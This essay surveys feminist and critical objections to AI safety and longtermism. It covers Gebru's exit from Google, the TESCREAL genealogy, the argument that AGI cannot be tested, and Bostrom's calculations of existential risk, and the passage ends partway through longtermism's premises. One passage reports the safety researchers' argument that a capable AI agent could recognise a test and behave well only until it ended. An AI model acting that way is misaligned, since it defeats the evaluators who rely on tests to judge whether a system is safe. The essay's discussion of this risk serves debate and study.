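# Feminist and critical objections to AI safety, existential risk and longtermism

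## The critics, their targets and how the dispute began

Timnit Gebru, Émile P. Torres, Emily M. Bender and allied scholars have pressed feminist and critical objections to AI safety since about 2020. They criticize people who treat human extinction as the gravest danger of artificial intelligence (AI). The critics hold that this fear reflects the outlook of a small technology elite, mostly white and mostly male, and that those who share it neglect people whom AI systems already harm. Their opponents answer that a system able to kill everyone would kill those people too, and that somebody has to work on preventing it. Many on both sides want governments to restrain the large AI companies, so the bitterness of the dispute is hard to understand without its history.

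### The terms, and the money behind them

AI ethics is research on the harms AI does to people and groups now, such as lending software that rejects applicants from one neighbourhood, a police camera that misidentifies someone, or poverty pay for the workers who label training data. AI safety here means research and policy aimed at preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, typically a system that escapes its makers' control or helps somebody build a weapon. Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to match or exceed people across most tasks. The field has no agreed definition of AGI, though several companies name it as their goal.

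An existential risk, or "x-risk", is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. A permanent world dictatorship would therefore qualify even if it killed few people. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders usually argue that if humanity survives, people not yet born may vastly outnumber the living, so a small cut in the chance of extinction could outweigh a large benefit today. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its founders began with poverty and cheap, well-tested remedies such as malaria nets, and many of its members later moved on to AI.

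One can hold any of these views without the others, but the same people and donors are often involved with several of them. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. William MacAskill, another founder, wrote the best-known popular defence of longtermism, *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the movement and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded longtermist projects until his exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours, an EA charity,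 steer graduates towards jobs in AI safety.

Critics of longtermism therefore find that some of the same funders also pay for AI safety work. But longtermism and AI safety overlap only partly, because someone who expects dangerous AI within twenty years can worry about it without a theory about the far future, and many safety researchers have no tie to effective altruism.

### Gebru and the Gender Shades audit

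Gebru grew up in Ethiopia, fled political violence there and sought asylum in the United States at 16, according to a profile by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. She earned a doctorate at Stanford's AI laboratory and, while still a student, co-founded Black in AI, which works to bring more Black researchers into the field.

Gebru's quarrel with the builders of AGI began before she was famous. When Sam Altman announced the founding of OpenAI in 2015, she wrote an angry open letter about it, according to *Minden szupi, szuper* (2026) on the Hungarian news site 24.hu. She called it a waste for self-absorbed billionaires to pour money into a godlike machine. She also remarked that those involved were a white technology magnate raised in South Africa under apartheid and a circle of white male investors and researchers around him. The letter already contains two complaints that recur throughout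 the later dispute, about who sets the agenda and where the money goes.

Gebru made her name with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of software that labels photographed faces male or female. She and Joy Buolamwini first examined the test sets that engineers used to measure such software. They sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin types, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one set and 86.2% of another. A classifier could fail badly on darker-skinned women and still earn a high overall score on these sets, because they contained so few of them. The researchers then built a new set, balanced by gender and skin type, and ran three commercial systems on it. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

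Buolamwini and Gebru tested a narrower task than facial recognition (identifying whose face a picture shows), although journalists often describe their audit as a facial recognition test. Their headline figure is the worst result among the three products. Neither point weakens the finding. The audit remains a standard example of what AI ethics researchers call a present harm, meaning a failure that anyone can measure, in a product already on sale, that affects a definite group of people.

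### The break with Google

Gebru joined Google in 2018 hoping to change the company from within, according to *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* in Communications of the ACM. She and the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, Bender and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-predicting systems that chatbots now use. Google's search engine already used one such model.

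What happened next is in dispute, but Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the two central emails, one from each side, in full. Gebru wrote that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before she started it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. A week before her holiday, she was called to a meeting at a few hours' notice. Her manager's manager, whom Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021) identifies as Megan Kacholia, told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru asked who had objected and why, but learned only that her manager could read to her from a confidential document. She replied in writing to the criticisms she could make out, and by her account nobody answered.

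Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave his staff a different account. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although the company required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. According to Dean, reviewers then found that it left out too much relevant research, such as newer work on making large models use less energy and reducing their bias. He said that Gebru had responded by setting conditions, including that she be told the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and had written that she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. Dean said that Google accepted her resignation.

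Gebru wrote on Twitter, "I hadn't resigned," in a message that Fabiani quoted in *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google. Why?* (2020). She said she had asked to settle a last day after her holiday, but Google ended her employment immediately. According to her, the company cited a different email, which she had sent to an internal list for women and their allies. In it, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody in charge would answer for the results, and said her own part of the company had hired only about 14% women that year. Both sides agreed that her departure followed Google's request that she withdraw the paper, Fortune (2020) reported.

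The accounts that Gebru was fired and that she resigned differ less than the headlines suggested. She set conditions and said she would leave if Google refused them. But even by Dean's account, she proposed to work out a leaving date, and Google picked one. Her sympathisers disagree about the reason for the firing. Her biography on the website of DAIR, the institute she later founded, attributes it to her complaints about workplace discrimination, while most press accounts attribute it to the paper.

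Some people doubted Dean's scholarly objection. In MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Bender pointed out that the draft drew on a wide range of work. The magazine counted 128 references and noted that the draft mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though it described those efforts as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest.

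Dean later apologised to staff for the way Google had handled Gebru's exit. In February 2021 the company dismissed Mitchell too, after an investigation into whether she had copied documents about Gebru's case. The paper came out the following month. According to MIT Technology Review, six people had worked on the draft. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists four names on the published version, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

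The dispute was between ethics researchers and their employer, Google, and did not involve AI safety researchers. People drew conclusions from it about the whole industry. *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020), an essay in Wired, identified two problems, a research workforce drawn from a mostly white and male elite and a field that depends on a handful of corporations for its funding. The critics later said that AI safety had both problems, with wealthy donors rather than Google providing the money.

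### Bender, Torres and the wider circle

Bender is a computational linguist who has taught at the University of Washington since 2003 and has served as president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in her field. Unlike her co-authors at Google, she had a tenured post, and she gave the draft to MIT Technology Review. She feared that the affair would have a chilling effect on AI ethics because so many experts in the field worked for the companies they studied.

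Torres, a philosopher, was once a longtermist and wrote about existential risk as a sympathetic insider. In 2021 Torres turned against the movement and, in magazine essays, called longtermism a dangerous ideology. Few other critics know the longtermist literature as well. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, that they regard as the ideology behind the race to AGI.

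Gebru opened the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), the institutional home of the critique, on 2 December 2021, a year to the day after she announced that Google had forced her out. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she said that AI "needs to be brought back down to earth". The Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation funded the institute, and The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) put its initial budget at $3.7 million. Critics of AI safety thus depend on philanthropy too, though their funders have other priorities and the initial sum was modest.

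According to Time, the institute studies both the badly paid workers, many in poorer countries, on whom the AI industry relies and the ideas that drive the builders of AGI. Its researchers also try to show what they would build instead. Raesetje Sefala uses satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes South African towns, and Asmelash Teka Hadgu develops machine translation for Amharic and Tigrinya. Krystal, an organiser who has done piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, campaigns for the platform's workers.

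Alex Hanna, a sociologist who had also worked on Google's Ethical AI team, became DAIR's director of research. She and Bender wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book for general readers that disputes the AI industry's claims. Alice Crary, a moral philosopher at the New School in New York, came to the debate from feminist philosophy and animal ethics. She objects to effective altruism and longtermism as moral outlooks.

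Mitchell later became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and her case shows that the camps are not entirely separate. In 2025 she signed an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's plan to escape the control of its non-profit parent. According to Fortune, the other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists who warn that AI could destroy humanity.

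### From ChatGPT to the present

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, an argument among specialists became a public one. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support, but Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter's framing in a reply published through DAIR. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

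Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023) appeared between those two dates and drew less notice. Its signatories were women and non-binary people of the "global majority", a term for the non-white peoples who make up most of humanity. They told journalists and lawmakers that technology executives and their publicists had for too long defined the risks in the press, while the harms fell disproportionately on the signatories' own communities. They asked reporters and officials to consult a wider range of experts. Someone who takes extinction seriously could fully grant this request for a place in the discussion.

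By 2026 the critics had won considerable public recognition. On 30 September Gebru received one of the year's four Right Livelihood Awards, a Swedish prize that the press often calls the alternative Nobel. In Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026), the jury honours her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology rooted in justice and lived experience, but takes no position on extinction or longtermism.

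Gebru's own account of these years has not yet been published, at least in Britain. Verso's page for the book, *Deep Unlearning*, describes it as part autobiography and part manifesto and gives a release date of 2 March 2027. The title seems to have changed, since her Scientific American author page, *Stories by Timnit Gebru*, lists a forthcoming "memoir and manifesto" called *The View from Somewhere*.

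The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports that Gebru, in a late-2026 interview with CNN, objected to treating AI chiefly as a matter of national security. She said that talk of rivalry between states and of future autonomous machines draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. She had directed much the same complaint at a handful of investors in 2015 and now directs it at governments as well.

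### Five claims that people run together

Critics and defenders alike tend to treat the critique as one position, to accept or reject whole. It contains at least five claims:

- Ancestry: the pursuit of AGI, and the movements around it, descend from eugenics and carry some of its values forward.
- Morality: longtermism is bad ethics, because it allows the interests of enormous numbers of possible future people to override the needs of people alive today.
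- Standpoint: a narrow social group has decided what counts as a catastrophe, and people in other positions can see dangers that this group misses.
- Hype: talk of machines that could end humanity exaggerates what AI can do and helps the companies that sell it.
- Distraction: concern about extinction draws attention, money or regulation away from harms that AI does now.

Each of these five objections can be right even if the other four are wrong, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The claim about ancestry is a matter for historians, and proving it would not settle whether a powerful system might escape human control. Someone who rejects longtermism and counts only people now living still has reason to fear a machine that could kill them. If the danger proves real, the charge of hype is wrong, but the danger can still receive more than its fair share of public money. And even if a careful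 study found that warnings of extinction displace nothing, a narrow group might still have drawn up the list of catastrophes.

The critics do not all rely on the same claims. Crary's objections are moral and would still apply if AGI arrived next year. Bender's case depends largely on claims about what language models are, and a convinced longtermist could accept most of it.

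## The charge that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics

In "The TESCREAL bundle", a paper in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), Gebru and Torres ask why so many rich companies treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence. They argue that the values behind the goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, a claim their institute, DAIR, summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They add that the eugenicists' racism, sexism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Anuja Jaiswal (2025), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists as their evidence the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and historians' work on eugenics and its offshoots.

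The paper also contains the engineering argument that nobody can test a system with no defined task. A reader can accept this argument and still reject the whole genealogy.

### Seven movements, one acronym

Torres proposed the acronym to save space. In the conversation transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two authors recall that they could hardly mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom in their draft without listing half a dozen movements. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and helped to found longtermism. He also wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

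The letters follow roughly the order in which the movements appeared. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, gives their beliefs and main figures, which come down to this:

| Movement | What its followers hold | A leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to exceed human limits on lifespan, intellect and the senses | Julian Huxley, biologist |
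| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, given free markets and new technology | Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will bring change too fast for people to follow | Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* |
| Cosmism | Minds that have left biology behind will spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel, AI researcher |
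| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason with less bias, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the blog LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, philosopher |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority | Hilary Greaves, philosopher |

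Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and treats extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as versions of it. Later movements have mostly absorbed extropianism. The cosmism in the list is the version Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), although Torres traces its history to Russian thinkers of the late nineteenth century.

### From Galton to the AGI companies

The lineage starts with Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that ability runs in families and that several generations of "judicious marriages" could produce a gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. Globaia recounts that California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 until 1979, and that Nazi Germany used the state's programme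 as a template. Gebru and Torres call this effort first-wave eugenics and stress that many of its supporters were utopians. Galton wrote a novel about a society whose members had to pass psychometric tests before they could reproduce.

The best-supported step in the claimed descent from Galton's eugenics to the pursuit of AGI is the one from eugenics to transhumanism, because Julian Huxley held both ideas. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, when he wrote that the human species could transcend itself if it wished, and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. As Torres explains the reasoning, if selective breeding can produce the best possible human beings, there is no obvious reason not to aim for something better than human. However, Huxley was not a typical eugenicist. He had co-written *We Europeans* (1935), which attacked Nazi race theory.

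Gebru and Torres use "second-wave eugenics" to mean the same ambition pursued by a different method. Controlling who has children takes many generations to change a population. Genetic engineering, developed in the 1970s, raised the prospect of improving people within one generation, and by individual choice. Some philosophers call this "liberal eugenics", and Torres says it is uncontroversial that transhumanism is a form of it.

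The strength of the charge depends largely on what one finds wrong with eugenics. Most people who condemn the first wave object to the forced sterilisations and the ranking of races and classes used to justify them. A couple who have their embryos screened for a fatal disease force nobody and need not rank people. Torres replies that a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom in practice, but this is a prediction, and one can oppose coercion without opposing enhancement. The comparison with the first wave is serious, however, if the ranking of people survived the change of method, so evidence about attitudes matters more than intellectual descent.

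The charge also requires a link between eugenics and AGI. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on AGI, in 2007, and took the term from a suggestion by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel said he wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had long sensed eugenic undertones in AI research, but that this book and Goertzel's manifesto persuaded her the link was direct. She also said that Goertzel had not been very influential in her part of the field. His hopes are good evidence of his own motives, but much weaker evidence of what motivates the thousands of engineers who adopted the term.

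Gebru and Torres therefore also trace the funding. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind won Thiel's backing after a 2010 conference on the Singularity, and Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested early in the company. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives in 2021, raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies.

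These payments show that people close to the seven movements helped to start several of the leading AI companies, but they explain less about the race that followed. By 2023 Microsoft had reportedly put $10 billion into OpenAI, far more than any early donor gave. Torres concedes, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls the bundle an equally integral part of the story. A company that expects AGI to make it rich doesn't need a vision of the future to invest in it, though the early backers may well have needed one when most researchers thought AGI a fringe pursuit.

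The genealogy also includes a shared belief that AGI will bring either paradise or the end of the world. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote of "paradise engineering" throughout the universe. Bostrom warned that doom was the "default outcome" of a superintelligence with the wrong goals, but still thought people should build one with the right goals. Torres divides the believers into accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, and "doomers", such as Yudkowsky. Torres thinks both groups believe AGI could bring a splendid future if it does not kill everybody, but disagree about how likely it is to do so.

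Gebru finds the same pattern in Musk's career. After Google bought DeepMind, he warned of catastrophe and helped to found OpenAI. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause, and about three months later he founded xAI. This part of the argument explains why people who say that AGI might destroy humanity set up companies to build it, which puzzles many outsiders. It gives less support to the claim that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics. Galton promised a better world, as Altman does, but so do socialists, missionaries and environmentalists, and the promise does not show that any of them inherited Galton's ideas.

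### Evidence that the old attitudes persist

The best-known evidence cited for the charge is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. He wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and then used a racial slur. Torres found the email, and Bostrom published an apology in January 2023. According to Torres in Truthdig, Bostrom apologised for the slur but did not retract the claim about race and intelligence, and later complained on his website about "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes" distracting him from what was important.

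That account omits that Bostrom's apology repudiated the whole email and said it did not represent his views, then or now. He took no position on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, saying that the question lay outside his expertise. Many readers found this evasive, but declining to take a position differs from standing by the original sentence.

Gebru and Torres also cite other messages to the list from 1996 in which, according to Globaia, leading members ranked races by intelligence, while some worried that the press would brand the movement "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". They also point to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, a founding text of the field. He included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". Bostrom played down the danger,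 noting that IQ scores had been rising for a century and arguing that other developments would overtake such a slow process. These included parents choosing genes for their children's intellect, which is what Gebru and Torres mean by second-wave eugenics. The passage shows that the old worry about breeding, and a newer remedy for it, were present in the literature on existential risk from the start, though it does not show that Bostrom feared the poor or any race.

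The remaining evidence mostly concerns IQ. Torres says that several leading longtermists have cited with approval Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), which suggested that genes might explain part of the gap in test scores between Black and white Americans. Contributors to the 2007 book on AGI remarked that the controversy over *The Bell Curve* had made general intelligence an unpopular subject. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a score called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Candidates earned points only for an IQ above 120, and a person with an average IQ of 100 lost points. The score gave the most weight to work on AI and little to work on poverty or climate change.

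PELTIV is stronger evidence than a stray email, because an organisation devised it and tried it on people. But as the word "instrumental" in its name indicates, the score estimated how useful somebody might be to a cause, much as a selective employer would, and it doesn't imply that people with lower scores matter less. Critics still have good reason to be uneasy about an altruistic movement that so easily confuses how useful people are with how much they matter.

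Torres adds one case unrelated to IQ. Peter Singer, the moral philosopher whose writing on poverty inspired effective altruism, co-wrote *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), which defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Disabled critics have objected to the argument for decades, for reasons that don't depend on AGI.

The emphasis on IQ troubles the critics because people have used intelligence as a measure of human worth, a history the philosopher Stephen Cave has traced. In his account, thinkers first treated mind as something all human beings possess equally, at least at birth, and later came to treat mental ability as a matter of degree. Men could then claim more of it than women, and colonisers more than the people they ruled. Eugenicists then put numbers on the difference. Cave takes from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins the idea that a ranking is most effective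 when people believe it is natural and inevitable.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a later paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, builds on this genealogy with the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argues that Western thought presents one kind of person as if it were humanity as a whole. On this reading, plans to save or perfect "humanity" rely on an idea of the human that excludes Black people.

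Cave's history applies more closely to people who call AGI a superior being and a worthy successor to us, because they rank AGI on the same scale of worth that was used to rank people. An engineer who counts how many tasks a program can do is not ranking anyone's worth.

Gebru and Torres worked from texts and press reports, so they can document what certain people said but cannot estimate how many others share such attitudes. Torres recalled being surprised at how discriminatory remarks seemed to "pop up everywhere" once one started looking, but a search for offensive statements will find some in any large movement that has argued online for thirty years. To show that prejudice is widespread among people who build AGI, or among people who fear it, somebody would have to sample them and compare the results with those for other engineers or academics. Still, the people Gebru and Torres quote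 include founders of the field, and Bostrom is not a marginal figure.

### One movement or several

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym helps outsiders follow the quarrel over AI by naming a worldview that the opposing sides share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to shape the future and that intelligences descended from us should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant hearing about elections for the first time.

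Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Brennan deals mainly with Torres's essays and does not discuss the claimed descent from eugenics, which has to be judged separately. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind AGI, makes a milder version of the same point and names Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

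James Hughes and Eli Sennesh go further and call the whole idea a conspiracy theory. Hughes is a left-wing sociologist who used to run the World Transhumanist Association. Writing in 2023 about the versions then circulating, he and Sennesh objected that the acronym TESCREAL groups socialists and liberals with libertarian billionaires and leaves out a long tradition of left-wing hope in technology. The label "conspiracy theory" fits poorly, because conspiracy theorists usually allege a secret plan, whereas Gebru and Torres rely on published manifestos, public grants and a mailing list that anyone can read. The objection to guilt by association is fairer, since a left-wing transhumanist and Peter Thiel could both want longer lives without wanting the same society.

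Torres answers that not everyone who fits under one of the letters is a "TESCREAList". Jaiswal quotes a similar concession from the paper, that these ideologies drive the race to AGI even though "not everyone associated with the goal" holds them. Other writers have overlooked this limit. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper about the quarrel between the ethics and alignment camps, reports that some critics trace *all* concern about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to eugenics.

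The answer would be more persuasive if Torres kept to one definition. Early in the Truthdig essay, Torres defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven movements. To answer Brennan, Torres needs the strict definition, which clearly excludes an effective altruist who buys malaria nets and has no interest in immortality. Showing how far the movement reaches requires the loose one, which includes a safety researcher who reads LessWrong and gives to a charity that effective altruists recommend.

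Gebru herself distinguished among the movements. She told the Truthdig audience that transhumanism unites the first four movements in the TESCREAL acronym, but that Rationalists and effective altruists need not be transhumanists. She thought all seven share the habit of maximising some total, such as happiness. That habit has a different ancestry, since utilitarians were adding up happiness long before Galton, and the founders of effective altruism were moral philosophers who began with global poverty. Gebru and Torres nevertheless trace all seven movements to first-wave eugenics. For the first four, their evidence is Huxley and the mailing lists. For effective altruism, it is mostly friendships, shared donors and later converts, which show that the movements grew together but don't establish a common origin.

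### What an ancestry can show

Other critics say that the argument commits the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a claim is true by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. For example, Galton worked out the statistical ideas of correlation and regression while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson, who developed them further, was, like Galton, a committed eugenicist. Medical researchers use both tools every day, and Galton's politics have no bearing on whether the tools can show that a drug works.

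For the same reason, an idea's ancestry cannot show that an estimate of risk is false. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI at about one in ten over the next century. Whether he is right depends on how capable AI systems become, whether their makers can control them and how governments respond, not on Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society. Brennan makes the related point that longtermists and Torres differ mainly over facts. Whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years.

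A genealogy can, however, affect how much one trusts a consensus. If a hundred people give similar estimates because they read the same blog and are paid by the same donors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements. This is a reason to look for people who reached the same view by another route, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio seem to have done. Gebru said that neither had belonged to the TESCREAL bundle, and Torres recalled that longtermists had once struggled to interest either man in superintelligence.

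Gebru attributes the change to personal influence. She said that Bengio became a full "doomer" after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and that one of Hinton's students, Ilya Sutskever, had co-founded OpenAI. She compares the belief to a secular religion. She may be right about who influenced whom, but people also change their minds because they hear a good argument, and one has to examine the argument to tell the difference.

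An idea's ancestry can also draw attention to assumptions that nobody has examined for a long time. Cave's history suggests that one of these is the belief that intelligence is a single quantity, that more of it is always better, and that a being with more of it ranks above the rest of us. The usual argument for fearing AI does not depend on this belief. It requires only a system that is very good at getting results and that pursues something its makers did not intend.

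Gebru and Torres aim their genealogy at both people who long for AGI and people who dread it, but it weakens the enthusiasts' argument more. People who promise that AGI will end hunger and stop climate change assume that the world lacks the intelligence to do so. Jaiswal objects that these problems persist for other reasons and that solving them takes cooperation and political change on a huge scale.

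### Systems with no defined task

The engineering argument is that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety," as Gebru and Torres write in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted. Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term, means a computer that matches the mental abilities of a clever, well-educated person. Pennachin and Goertzel had in mind a program with its own worries and feelings. Engineers can test a bridge because somebody has specified the loads and winds it must withstand, but nobody can write such a specification for a machine that is supposed to do anything.

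One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 and advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". Meta could have tested it on the first two tasks, but "and more" didn't specify anything to test. Meta took the public demonstration down after three days. By then, users had made Galactica produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

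In the AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, a speaker recalls that older transcription software misheard words but did not invent whole passages. The speaker blames the inventions on the fashion for models that attempt everything at once, such as Whisper, OpenAI's model for both transcription and translation. A doctor checking the notes of a consultation may miss an invented sentence because it can read perfectly well, whereas a misheard word often looks wrong.

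A system meant for every purpose also needs data on every subject, and its builders seldom know what they have collected. In December 2023, the maintainers of LAION-5B, a set of about five billion images used to train image generators, withdrew it because a researcher had found child sexual abuse material in it. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build what they call well-scoped systems instead, such as a program that detects one crop disease or translates one language. Developers of such systems can say what the program is for, gather suitable data and measure how often it fails.

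They argue that the race to AGI draws funding away from this kind of work. The chief technology officer of Lesan, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although the large models performed poorly in those languages. He has an obvious interest, and one company's trouble with investors doesn't establish a general pattern. But the case does show how a company's claim that its models can do everything can hurt a competitor with a better specialised product.

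Gebru and Torres have a strong case against a company that declares its general-purpose system safe without qualification, but a weaker one against a customer who uses that system for a single job and checks the results. A hospital that wants a general model only to draft discharge letters can test it on that task, and the developer can check whether the same model will help somebody make a weapon. Such tests can reveal faults and dangers, but they cannot establish that none remain, because nobody can list every way millions of customers will use the model.

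Some prominent safety researchers reached a similar conclusion in the same month, April 2024. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in Science that a sufficiently capable AI agent that plans over long periods might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, so passing would be weak evidence that it was safe. They added that a test realistic enough to deceive the agent might itself be dangerous. They proposed that governments bar developers from building such agents beyond a certain level of capability.

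Gebru and Torres attribute the problem to the missing specification, so they think a narrow, well-defined task would solve it. Cohen and his colleagues argue that even an agent with a precisely defined task, such as earning as much reward as possible, is dangerous if it plans well enough. The ban they propose would not have covered Galactica, which wrote text on request and did no long-term planning.

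## The moral case against longtermism

Longtermism requires a view about people who might live a million years from now, and its critics call that view immoral. One can support a ban on long-planning agents, or prefer narrow, testable systems, without taking any view about such people. Torres objects mainly to what longtermist arithmetic could be used to excuse. Crary and other feminist philosophers object to settling moral questions by such arithmetic at all, even when it counts only the living.

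### Bostrom's calculation

The sum that critics quote most often comes from Bostrom's paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). Bostrom supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. He then asked what a very small cut in the risk of extinction would be worth. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million, so the answer is:

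10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that this cut in existential risk is worth "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives". Few charities can do that much good. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that saving a life with malaria nets costs several thousand dollars, so saving 100 million lives at that price would cost hundreds of billions.

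Bostrom thought the estimate conservative, because it leaves out settlement in space and minds that run on computers. When he included them, he arrived at 10⁵⁴ years of life, or about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". (The figures multiply out to far more than that, but nothing in the dispute depends on it.)

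### The premises that do the work

Anyone who finds these results absurd has to reject at least one of the assumptions behind them. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013), a doctoral dissertation that longtermists often cite, sets out these assumptions: adding good lives to the world makes it better; a life counts equally whenever it occurs; the value of one period of history does not depend on how well other periods go; and a gamble is worth its expected value, meaning the value of the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it.

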